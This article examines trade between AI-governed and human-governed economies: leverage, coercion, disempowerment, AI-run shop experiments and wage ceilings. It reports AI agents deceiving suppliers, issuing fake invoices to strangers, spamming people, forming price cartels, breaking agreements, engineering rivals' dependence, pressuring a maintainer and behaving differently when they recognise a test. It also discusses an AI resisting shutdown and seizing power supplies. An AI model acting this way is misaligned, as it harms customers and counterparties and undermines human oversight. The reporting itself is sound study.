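# Trade between AI-governed and human-governed economies: gains, leverage and the spread of influence

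## What is an AI-governed economy, and what would trading with one mean?

An AI-governed economic system is a firm, market or territory in which AI systems make the decisions on production, investment and exchange without a person approving each one. In a human-governed system, people make those decisions or can reverse them, directly or through institutions that answer to them. No large AI-governed economy exists, but small pieces of one do. Algorithms already drive pricing on digital platforms (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*), and at least one start-up has put an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) in charge of a shop. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect the present course to lead to a vast, unplanned economy of such agents, with few barriers between it and the human one. Economists, lawyers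 and AI safety researchers have so far used mostly models and thought experiments to study how trade between the two systems would affect each, because there is little to observe.

### Deciding and owning

Whether an economy is AI-governed depends on who makes the decisions, not on who owns the businesses. Owners often leave decisions to others, as when an airline's shareholders don't set its ticket prices.

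With AI, the difference between running a business and owning it is easy to miss. The website of Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, describes it as the city's "first AI-owned boutique". An AI agent called Luna does run the shop. According to the news site blooloop, Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and interviewed and hired the staff. But the start-up Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, and SFist (2026) reported that Andon Labs also employs and pays the people whom Luna manages. Luna could hardly own the shop anyway. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner may take whatever it earns. So the shop is AI-governed in its daily trade, but people own it, and Andon Labs could presumably close it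 at any time.

Control here means authority rather than skill. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) separates autonomy as a capability (the agent can make sound decisions with minimal oversight) from autonomy as a right (somebody has let it allocate resources and act on its decisions). For example, an AI may be able to run a warehouse but have no permission to order stock.

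An owner's control can also weaken without any change in ownership. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them in real time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms that insist on strict human oversight would probably lose ground to firms that do not. The owner can still sell the business or shut it down, but the power to reverse smaller decisions is useful only if somebody notices the bad ones in time.

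### Three cases

The mildest case is an AI agent that buys and sells on behalf of a person, called its principal. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two people whose AI assistants try to book the same holiday lodging for the same date. One user cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants bid, and the winner pays the other for giving way, in a currency that agents use among themselves. The losing assistant can then spend that money on something its user wants more. The users set the aims and bear the results, but they don't approve any of these steps.

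One such assistant does not make an economy, but a market where most of the buyers and sellers were assistants would be AI-governed, even if people owned all the money in it. Hadfield and Koh explain why that could matter to people outside the market. Nobody can specify everything they want, so an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing. These mistakes cancel out if they are random and each buyer is small, but if many agents err in the same direction, prices stop reflecting what people want. The lodging auction is only an illustration, but agents of this kind exist. In January 2025, OpenAI released one that operates a web browser.

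In the second case, AI runs a firm or a zone, people own it, and their courts have authority over it. Andon Market is a current example, though people do some of the work. One of the founders said, in an interview quoted by SFist, that the company had helped with the lease and permits. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for larger versions, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It would hold property, make contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name. AI managers would act for it using a secure digital certificate, and its human owners would have to disclose their identities. Existing company law is an obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. A port where AI set the tariffs and allotted the berths, while a state kept the land title and the courts, would also fit this case, but there is no known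 example.

The third case is an economy of self-owning AIs, which keep and spend what they earn instead of passing it to a human owner. The law could make AIs self-owning. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a right, which no country has enacted, for AIs to own their weights (the learned numbers that define a model) and the computers they run on. This right would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity.

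It could also come about in practice, without any change in the law. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes agents that would have identities independent of any human operator and their own cryptographic wallets. Spending from such a wallet requires its secret key, so if only the agent has the key, no owner can take the money. The project page *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that would earn revenue, store it, and pay for its own computing and storage. In July 2026 an individual engineer drafted a procedure by which an agent with no person or organisation behind it could register and so become eligible for certain payments (Morrison (2026), in *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*), though the draft is not a standard.

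The third case is conjecture, apart from small experiments. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* claims that something like it exists, and cites Sovra, an AI cartoonist that the company built itself. Even if the company's account of its own product is accurate, an AI cartoonist with a wallet is far from an economy.

The second and third cases are not sharply separated. The human owners of an A-corp could take all its assets as dividends and wind it up. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a profitable one might find it sensible to pay the AIs a kind of salary, by letting them spend some of the firm's assets on their own goals. An AI paid this way would in practice own itself to a small degree, even though it was still legally property.

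### What each side could sell

The AI side would sell mostly things made of information: software, engineering designs, research, and services such as bookkeeping or legal drafting. The human side starts out with nearly everything else. In Salib and Goldstein's standard example, people give an AI some computing power to use as it likes, and the AI invents a vaccine for them. People can offer this because they own all the computers, the land under them and the power stations that supply them. The AI would have good reason to want the computing power. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that large language models, unlike most software, cost real money every time they run, so an agent that wants to keep running has to find computing power and pay for it.

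People can also sell physical work, as Luna's staff do. They can sell legal protection, because all but the simplest trade depends on property and contract law. A producer that cannot enforce a contract must ask for payment in advance or risk not being paid. People can also be customers, and a producer that wants dollars will want some of their spending, which makes up around 70% of the American economy according to a figure Kulveit and colleagues cite.

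People disagree about how long the items on this list will stay valuable. Better robots would shorten the list, but comparative advantage might preserve some of it, because a party that is worse at producing everything can still be the one that gives up the least of other goods to produce a particular one.

### A town and its medicines

Suppose a town needs 10,000 courses of an antibiotic a year. Its own small plant makes them for $100 each. An AI-run producer across the river makes the same drug for $30 a course and offers it at $60. By buying from that producer, the town would save $400,000 a year and the producer would earn $300,000. Both would be better off, as long as nothing else changes.

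A party's outside option is what it would have if it stopped trading with its partner. In the first year, the town's outside option is its own plant. A break would cost the town the $400,000 it saves by trading and the producer its $300,000, so neither has much leverage over the other.

But a town does not keep an idle drug plant for long. Five years later, the plant has closed because buying the drug was cheaper, the chemists have moved away, and the next-best supplier charges $250 and needs three months to deliver. If trade stopped now, the town would lose $1.9 million a year and go three months without antibiotics. The producer would still lose at most $300,000, and less if other towns bought the stock. The producer now has leverage, meaning it can win concessions because its partner would lose more if trade stopped. The drug and its price are the same as in year one, and nobody needed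 to plan the change.

Leverage can go unused for years. It becomes economic coercion when the producer threatens to cut off or worsen the trade unless the town complies. For example, the producer might threaten to stop deliveries until the council sells it the meadow by the river for a data centre. The line between bargaining and coercion is blurry, because any seller who names a price is in a sense threatening to withhold the goods. It also depends on what else the stronger party is allowed to do. Salib and Goldstein argue that if people could lawfully destroy AIs at will, people's offers to AIs would resemble threats more than bargains. They compare this to the Portuguese inquisitors, who used the threat of inquisition to extort money from rich Jewish merchants.

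The town may instead have more leverage. If the producer's computers run on the town's power station and a new site would take two years to build, the council can threaten the producer.

Spillover can happen without anyone making a threat. If the producer expands and bids for more electricity, the baker's bill goes up. Once the old plant's wages and taxes disappear and the producer becomes the town's largest taxpayer, councillors start to wonder, unprompted, how it would react to a new by-law. Shocks can also come from outside the town. If the producer buys its ingredients in a market of AI agents and that market collapses overnight, the pharmacy could be empty within the week. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse widely attributed to automated trading, and warn that a similar crash among AI agents could reach the wider economy. How far it spread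 would depend on permeability, their term for how much events in either economy affect the other.

Through either leverage or spillover, trade can influence what the town does as well as what it buys. The town's defences depend on which of the three cases it faces. If people own the producer, the council can take it to court, and a judge can make orders that the owners have to obey. A self-owning producer has no human owners for a judge to give orders to. Hadfield and Koh observe that legal personhood for AI agents would require them to hold assets that a court could seize. If the producer keeps its money in a wallet that no court can open, the town's only defence is its outside option.

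### Peace, or the way control passes

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to keep the peace between AIs and humans. They start from an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner has reason to switch it off or retrain it, the AI has reason to resist, and in their model each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does. Enforceable contracts change these incentives. An attack yields a single gain, whatever the loser has now, while trade yields a small gain each time for as long as both sides survive. Over enough exchanges, the gains from trade add up to more than the gain from attacking. A general non-aggression treaty would not work, because a side that broke it might leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as one vaccine for one block of computing time. In the town's case, a producer that earns $300,000 a year from a customer has a reason to want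 that customer to keep doing well.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could disempower people without attacking them. Disempowerment here means losing the ability to steer the economy or the state. The economy serves people fairly well today, they argue, partly because it depends on them to work and to spend their wages, so a firm or state that neglects them suffers. That dependence ends once AI does the work and also picks the suppliers and investments. People might even grow richer while losing this control. On this view, the town makes a sensible purchase every year for twenty years and ends up with a council that can't refuse its supplier anything.

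Arbel and colleagues answer a version of this worry by comparing A-corps with the alternative. The returns from automation will go to somebody, they argue, quite possibly a handful of AI companies, whereas a state could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and people would still have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues have less confidence in the vote. They write that a state that relies on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

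Both expectations could come true. A town can live at peace with its supplier for decades and still end up taking instructions from it. The two camps disagree about whether people will continue to have something the AI side needs. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade in resources alone would restrain AIs only until the resources had changed hands, and that afterwards their case for peace depends on human labour keeping some value. They think it may keep that value for a long time, while Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on the prospect that it will not.

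## What has happened when AI systems have traded with people?

Nobody can test either expectation on a whole economy yet. But AI systems have traded with people since at least 2025, and some of the people who set up these trades kept detailed records. Although the sums are small, the records show who got the better deal and whether the AI lied, colluded or applied pressure.

Some trade between AI systems and people is already ordinary. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can make purchases for their users. x402, a payment protocol Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a program pay for data or a web service as part of the request. Some agents hold cryptocurrency that they can spend without a person's signature.

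Other AI systems have sold goods to people. By August 2025 Andon Labs, the start-up behind the San Francisco boutique, had put seven vending machines run by AI agents into the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay people at Andon Labs to do physical jobs such as restocking. In 2026 Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over its operations. Business boomed, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

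### Shops that lost money

Not every AI shopkeeper has done so well. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at saying no. In its *Project Vend* report on the second phase, Anthropic (2025) wrote that employees had goaded Claudius into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

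Here the AI's owner lost out to customers who knew exactly what they were doing. The second phase added sites in New York and London, and newer models and better tools made the shop profitable. But The Decoder reported that people could still manipulate the AI and that it still made legal errors. Without strict guidelines, the agents were often too friendly to do business well.

In December 2026, Andon Labs tested AI models in running businesses that sold to the public. For its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. Each business had 77 hours to turn a profit without human help, using $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and web hosting (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules forbade unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds, delivery within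 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

All fifteen businesses lost money, about $2,700 in total. They made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude's businesses, and brought in $698, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. One of Claude's businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales but lost $503, the most of any business. GPT-6.2 Astra's five businesses sold nothing but ranked first because they lost only $89 on average. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, and attributed this more to pessimism than to data.

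Many human founders would also have been losing money after only three days. The owner again bore the loss. Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, so most of the money it lost went to whoever sold the adverts.

Bystanders fared worse in a test with looser rules. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The models earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from the forum Hacker News and bombarded them with email until one user started a public thread to complain.

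Of these experiments, those invoices are the clearest case of an AI trying to take real people's money by deceit. The attempt failed, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The company itself lost nearly $3,200, most of it on computing. In an earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over an existing phone app for 24 hours, with instructions to make it grow as much as possible. It lied and sent spam, but gained only five users and no revenue, and lost $447.

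### Stronger and weaker bargainers

These agents all dealt with people directly, whereas in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) an AI agent represented each side of the sale. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting anyone. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

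Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, but nobody would carry out the deals made in them. In two of the four markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees did not know which model they had. Their goods and instructions were the same in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare how the same person did with each model.

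People with Opus as their agent completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences could be too high, because Opus may also have been better at spotting good opportunities.

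The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they and their colleagues rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, a moderate preference for Opus could easily go undetected. Still, these employees had seen the results of all four markets side by side, which a real shopper never does.

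Nobody actually bore these losses, because Opus represented everyone in the market whose deals went ahead. The price differences came from ordinary haggling rather than deception, although Anthropic mentions that agents invented some details. One agent, for example, excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and Anthropic found no significant effect after accounting for that. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less either. So a person with a weak agent may not be able to make up for it with sterner instructions, although Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents do. The evidence on model strength is more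 consistent. Anthropic describes its results as similar to those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who studied how a model's size affects its ability to negotiate.

An agent can also bargain well for the wrong thing. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Hadfield and Koh expect this sort of mistake because people can't specify everything they want. The employees who took part were volunteers, and 46% of them said they would pay for such a service.

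### Lies, cartels and wholesale discounts

Agents had little reason to cheat in Project Deal, but they have plenty in Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets a vending machine, $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It is told that only its final bank balance will count. It looks for wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and may trade or make agreements with each other.

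Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports many lies to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another wholesaler that it was paying $1.00, a price its supplier had refused to give it. The wholesaler matched the fake quote, and so may have given up as much as 35 cents a can without any sign that something was wrong. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

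GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of not telling suppliers when they had shipped an order twice.

| Model | Average balance after one year | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for; did not collude |
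| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds; did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it |

The model that never lied earned the most, so a model can do well in this market without lying. But the models differ in skill as well as honesty, and a given model might still earn more by lying, as Opus 5.5 did when it lied to get cheaper sodas. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) gives some support to that view. Andon Labs found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier release, which also performed worse than its predecessors. Conduct changes a good deal from one release to the next, and not always for the better, so any single release is a poor basis for predicting how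 AI traders in general will behave.

Some models cheated rivals and customers as well as suppliers. In a price cartel, sellers agree to keep prices up at the expense of customers, who usually have no way of knowing. Claude Fable 5 started the only price collusion in its Arena games and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, citing TechCrunch. After dropping one deal, Opus 5 did not tell Kimi K3 for a week, and during that time both of Kimi K3's competitors cut their prices. Opus 5 made up competing supplier bids to reach an average balance that was a record at the time, TechRepublic reported in *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*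 (2026).

The cases most relevant to leverage involve wholesale supply. Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 had a similar plan for a competitor, and in its reasoning described the aim as "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A rival could turn down such a discount, but one that accepted it and dropped its other suppliers would find the next offer harder to refuse. Outside these simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that an AI agent had put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project.

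People disagree about how much simulations reveal about real conduct. Shortly before Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Perhaps Opus 5 cheated suppliers because it could tell that they weren't real. Petersson, of Andon Labs, isn't reassured by that possibility. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

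Recognising a test can also make a model too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected a set-up when a supplier closed down, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. A model's balance at the end of the simulated year therefore depends partly on what it believes about its situation, and its honesty may too.

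### Agents that pay to keep running

Unlike Vending-Bench, which tells its agents to run a business, *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested whether agents would trade with each other without being told to. No people took part. The experiment ran 24 small worlds for up to 25 days, each with six agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day, plus a little every time it called its model, and dropped out when it had none left, so an idle agent would last about twelve days. Three cybersecurity tasks were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to the agents that got and solved them. Agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but their instructions didn't tell them what economic strategy to follow.

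In a separate trial world without paid work, the agents exchanged 83 messages but transferred no energy. In the main twelve worlds, which had paid work, they made 86 transfers, though two of those worlds had none. In 34 cases, the energy went to an agent that could not have covered the next day's charge, and 30 of those agents survived it. Across all 24 worlds, there were also 20 loans. Only one world lacked paid work, so the comparison supports only tentative conclusions. The models had also learned from much human writing about wages, debts and elections, so they had been taught something about trade even though nobody asked them to trade.

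An elected leader had little power unless it also controlled the work. In six of the twelve main worlds, the leader decided who got the tasks. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but the system assigned tasks at random. Inequality was higher where the leader assigned the tasks, by 0.085 on a scale that combines gaps in access to work with gaps in energy (0 would mean perfect equality). These leaders gave themselves a larger share of the tasks. But they also left fewer days' work unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without a task was shorter, so the other agents benefited in some ways too.

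Some agents traded votes for work. One asked another for its support in an election and promised it one of the three task slots. The first agent won, gave the tasks to three other agents, and later confessed, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Clear breaches like this were rare, and the researchers counted only two. They counted a breach only if the promiser won, controlled the tasks and withheld the promised one even though every stated condition had been met.

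In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents keep operating at any energy balance. Transfers fell to one, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where agents could run out. Yet the agents still competed for office and promised each other tasks in exchange for votes. Need seems to have produced the gifts and loans, but agents bargained over scarce work even when their survival did not depend on it.

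### Owners who could stop the experiment

In all of these experiments, people owned the agents and could stop them. Bottleneck Labs disabled its agents' email accounts. The businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench each started with a fixed $1,000, a crude version of the spending limits in some proposals for regulating agents.

Who owns an AI may not matter much in bargaining. An agent that haggles better gets a better price whoever keeps the money, so the main result of Project Deal should carry over to trade with a self-owning AI. The side with the weaker agent would pay more and might not notice. The difference would be larger for something like the broken folding bicycle in Anthropic's office, which was the only one there and had no list price, than for a drink that a shopper can see for less next door. Similarly, fake quotes would stop working on suppliers who checked them.

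These trials provide little evidence about dependence. In the example of the town and its medicines, the producer gained leverage because the town closed its own plant and lost its chemists over years. The longest real trial with a stated length lasted about a month, and an office worker who disliked Claudius's prices could walk to a shop. No agent had years to reinvest its profits, as a self-owning AI might, and the sums were far too small to move market prices or affect tax revenue. Recorded sales from the seven vending machines, Project Deal and the fifteen businesses total roughly $19,000. The closest parallel to the town's closed plant is Fable 5's plan to make a simulated competitor depend on it for stock.

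## Would an AI-run economy have reason to trade with people?

In these trials, AI agents paid people for jobs the agents could not do themselves, such as restocking vending machines. Good robots would remove that reason to trade. But economists have long argued that hiring someone can be worthwhile even if they are worse than you at everything, so an AI-governed economy might still have a use for people even if AI systems could do every job better. This argument is correct, but its conclusion is weaker than it seems.

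### Hiring someone worse than you

The opportunity cost of doing something is the value of the best alternative you give up. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who would do Alice's tax return in one hour for $300. Alice could do the return herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires Betty and comes out $200 ahead. Alice has the absolute advantage in tax returns because she is faster, but Betty has the comparative advantage because she gives up less to do one.

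The economist Noah Smith (2024) applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment and a human doctor produces $200. If the computing power used for that appointment could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient. Together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient instead, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at other work, which is probably not much.

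This reason to trade exists only because computing power is limited. A lawyer with unlimited hours would do her own taxes. An AI can copy itself, so it doesn't run out of hours, but every copy needs chips to run on, while human brains and muscles don't. Econlib, an economics website, also describes time as the limit for people and computing power as the limit for AI. As long as there is too little computing power for AI to do everything worth doing, some work is left for people.

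Smith's critics often reply that chips will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a society with more AI would be richer and would find more valuable uses for it, so using it on minor jobs would mean giving up more. Smith says only that people could keep well-paid jobs, not that they will. One of Smith's worries is the speed of change. If AI took over medicine and then, ten years later, became too valuable elsewhere to use on patients, the medical schools would have withered in the meantime, leaving the same problem as in the town that let its drug plant close.

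### Short of chips or short of electricity

Salib and Goldstein say such trade could last only if human labour uses little of whatever resource limits the AI, and the AI always has something valuable to do with more of that resource. Their example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It can always use more of the resource because there are infinitely many primes.

Suppose this AI is short of chips. It could use robots to maintain its servers, but steering them would take chips it could use to find primes, so it hires people instead. In return, it can give them things it can easily provide, such as a vaccine formula, or even electricity, since it has more than its chips can use. This arrangement could last however clever the AI became.

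Now suppose the AI has plenty of chips but too little electricity. People need energy too, including for food and heating. The AI is better than people at maintaining servers, so it can do the work with less energy than a human worker would consume. Hiring people would therefore leave it less energy for finding primes. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

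Smith makes the same exception and compares people with horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once cars arrived, the city land used for stables and the time people spent on horses were worth more in other uses. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith added that the real danger is data centres taking too much land and energy, and favoured some legal limit on them.

Smith thinks chips are the more likely limit. Turning energy into computing power is hard and expensive, and according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed much less. But if chip factories became easy to build, an AI economy that had been short of chips could run short of power instead. Its human workers would then become a burden, even though they were as good at their jobs as before.

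### The ceiling on wages

Even an AI that is short of chips would pay a worker no more than the value of the chip time her work saves. Suppose an hour of her work saves 0.1 GPU-hour (six minutes on one AI chip). Her wage then cannot exceed $10 an hour if a GPU-hour is worth $100, or $1 an hour if a GPU-hour is worth $10.

At a wage of 80 cents an hour, both sides would still gain. The AI would save 20 cents an hour, and the worker would have 80 cents she would otherwise lack. Comparative advantage implies that there is a wage at which both sides gain, but that wage may be too low to live on. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, comparative advantage also doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who gets most of the gains.

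*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives this ceiling from a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any kind of work given enough computing power. The ceiling applies whoever the employer is. For example, a bookkeeper can't charge her neighbours much more than they would pay for an AI bookkeeper. Some customers would pay extra for a human therapist, but Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, so therapists would still face a ceiling, though a higher one.

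People may not escape the ceiling by specialising in jobs that AI leaves to them. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith's argument, like most models, rests on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the situation it was meant for. The textbook case assumes that each side has a fixed amount of labour, but an AI economy can keep adding chips while the number of people stays roughly the same. For example, if people did all the roofing and the economy could not grow without more roofs, roofs would become so expensive that AI would start building them too. The cost of having AI build a roof would then limit what a roofer could charge.

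Restrepo calls work of this kind bottleneck work, and concludes that AI would eventually do at least some of each type. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or crafts. But their pay would also stay below the ceiling, because otherwise AI would take over that work.

The ceiling differs from job to job. It falls when better software does the same work with less computing power. If the work in the example took 0.05 GPU-hours instead of 0.1, the ceiling would drop from $10 to $5. The ceiling is high for jobs that take machines a lot of computing power. If a robot needed five GPU-hours to do what a roofer does in one hour, the roofer could earn up to $50 an hour even if a GPU-hour cost $10.

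*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on this possibility. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take machines far more computing power than mathematics does. If essential physical work takes enough computing power, people could keep doing that work for a long time and keep a share of the economy's income. Salib and Goldstein add that useful training data may be hard to get for some jobs, and that AIs trained on human writing might simply prefer people to do certain things, though they call this speculative.

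Smith and Restrepo disagree about whether the ceiling on wages keeps rising as the economy grows. Smith expects the opportunity cost of using AI to rise without limit, which would pull wages up. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed level, so wages stop growing while total output continues to grow, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that total computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. All human brains together manage perhaps 10^28, using the high end of Restrepo's range for a single brain.

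Workers could earn a good income from even a tiny share of an enormous economy. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before. A competitive economy already puts workers where they add the most, so they must be earning at least that much outside the zone. This is compatible with a wage of $1 an hour partly because prices would fall too. If bread took only labour to make, a loaf that needed an hour of work would cost about $1, because AI could do that work for $1.

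But bread also takes land and energy, and Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If AI firms bid up the price of farmland, the loaf might cost $5 while an hour of work still earned $1. Restrepo thinks this problem would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The result also concerns workers as a group, so some could lose a great deal even if the total went up.

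### Wages too low to live on

An essay from Epoch AI, a research group, is more pessimistic. Its author guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence (the minimum needed to stay alive) within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

The argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Suppose output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital grows or technology improves. An AGI that can do any job counts as another worker. If a is 0.6, ten times as many workers would cut the wage by about 60%, and technology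 would have to become about 2.5 times as productive to restore it.

The short-run danger to wages is that AIs could multiply faster than the things workers use. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an immense job. But AIs could also help build railways and invent better ones, and according to the essay, wages might rise for many years as a result.

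The long-run argument is that invention must eventually slow down. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy limit growth, and each additional AI lowers wages. The world before the Industrial Revolution was similar, except that wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because human workers died and labour became scarce. An AI may need less energy than a person to do the same work, so wages could keep falling after people could no longer live on them.

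The odds are the author's judgement, not a result of the formula. The long-run argument is hard to fault if AIs can replace people at everything and the number of AIs keeps growing, but it gives no date. The 20-year figure depends mostly on how fast AIs could build factories and other capital, and nobody has good evidence about that.

High wages in the meantime would not show that people's work will stay valuable, because wages could be higher than ever shortly before they fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh find that automation first raises wages and then lowers them. As Smith summarises their model, wages can soar as long as a few tasks remain that only people can do, and then collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last one. Restrepo finds that the fall would be gradual if a shortage of chips held automation back, but sudden if firms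 had plenty of chips and were waiting only for the software.

People with low wages could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, as the Epoch AI essay itself points out. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power, and suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

How well this works depends on who owns the AI. If people own it, the profits reach at least some of them. Smith's essay assumes that people do, but lists the possibility of this changing as a worry. If AIs owned themselves, people could still collect rent on any land, power stations and chips they hadn't sold. Anyone who owned nothing would depend on tax-funded support or other people's generosity.

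### Ants, and taking without paying

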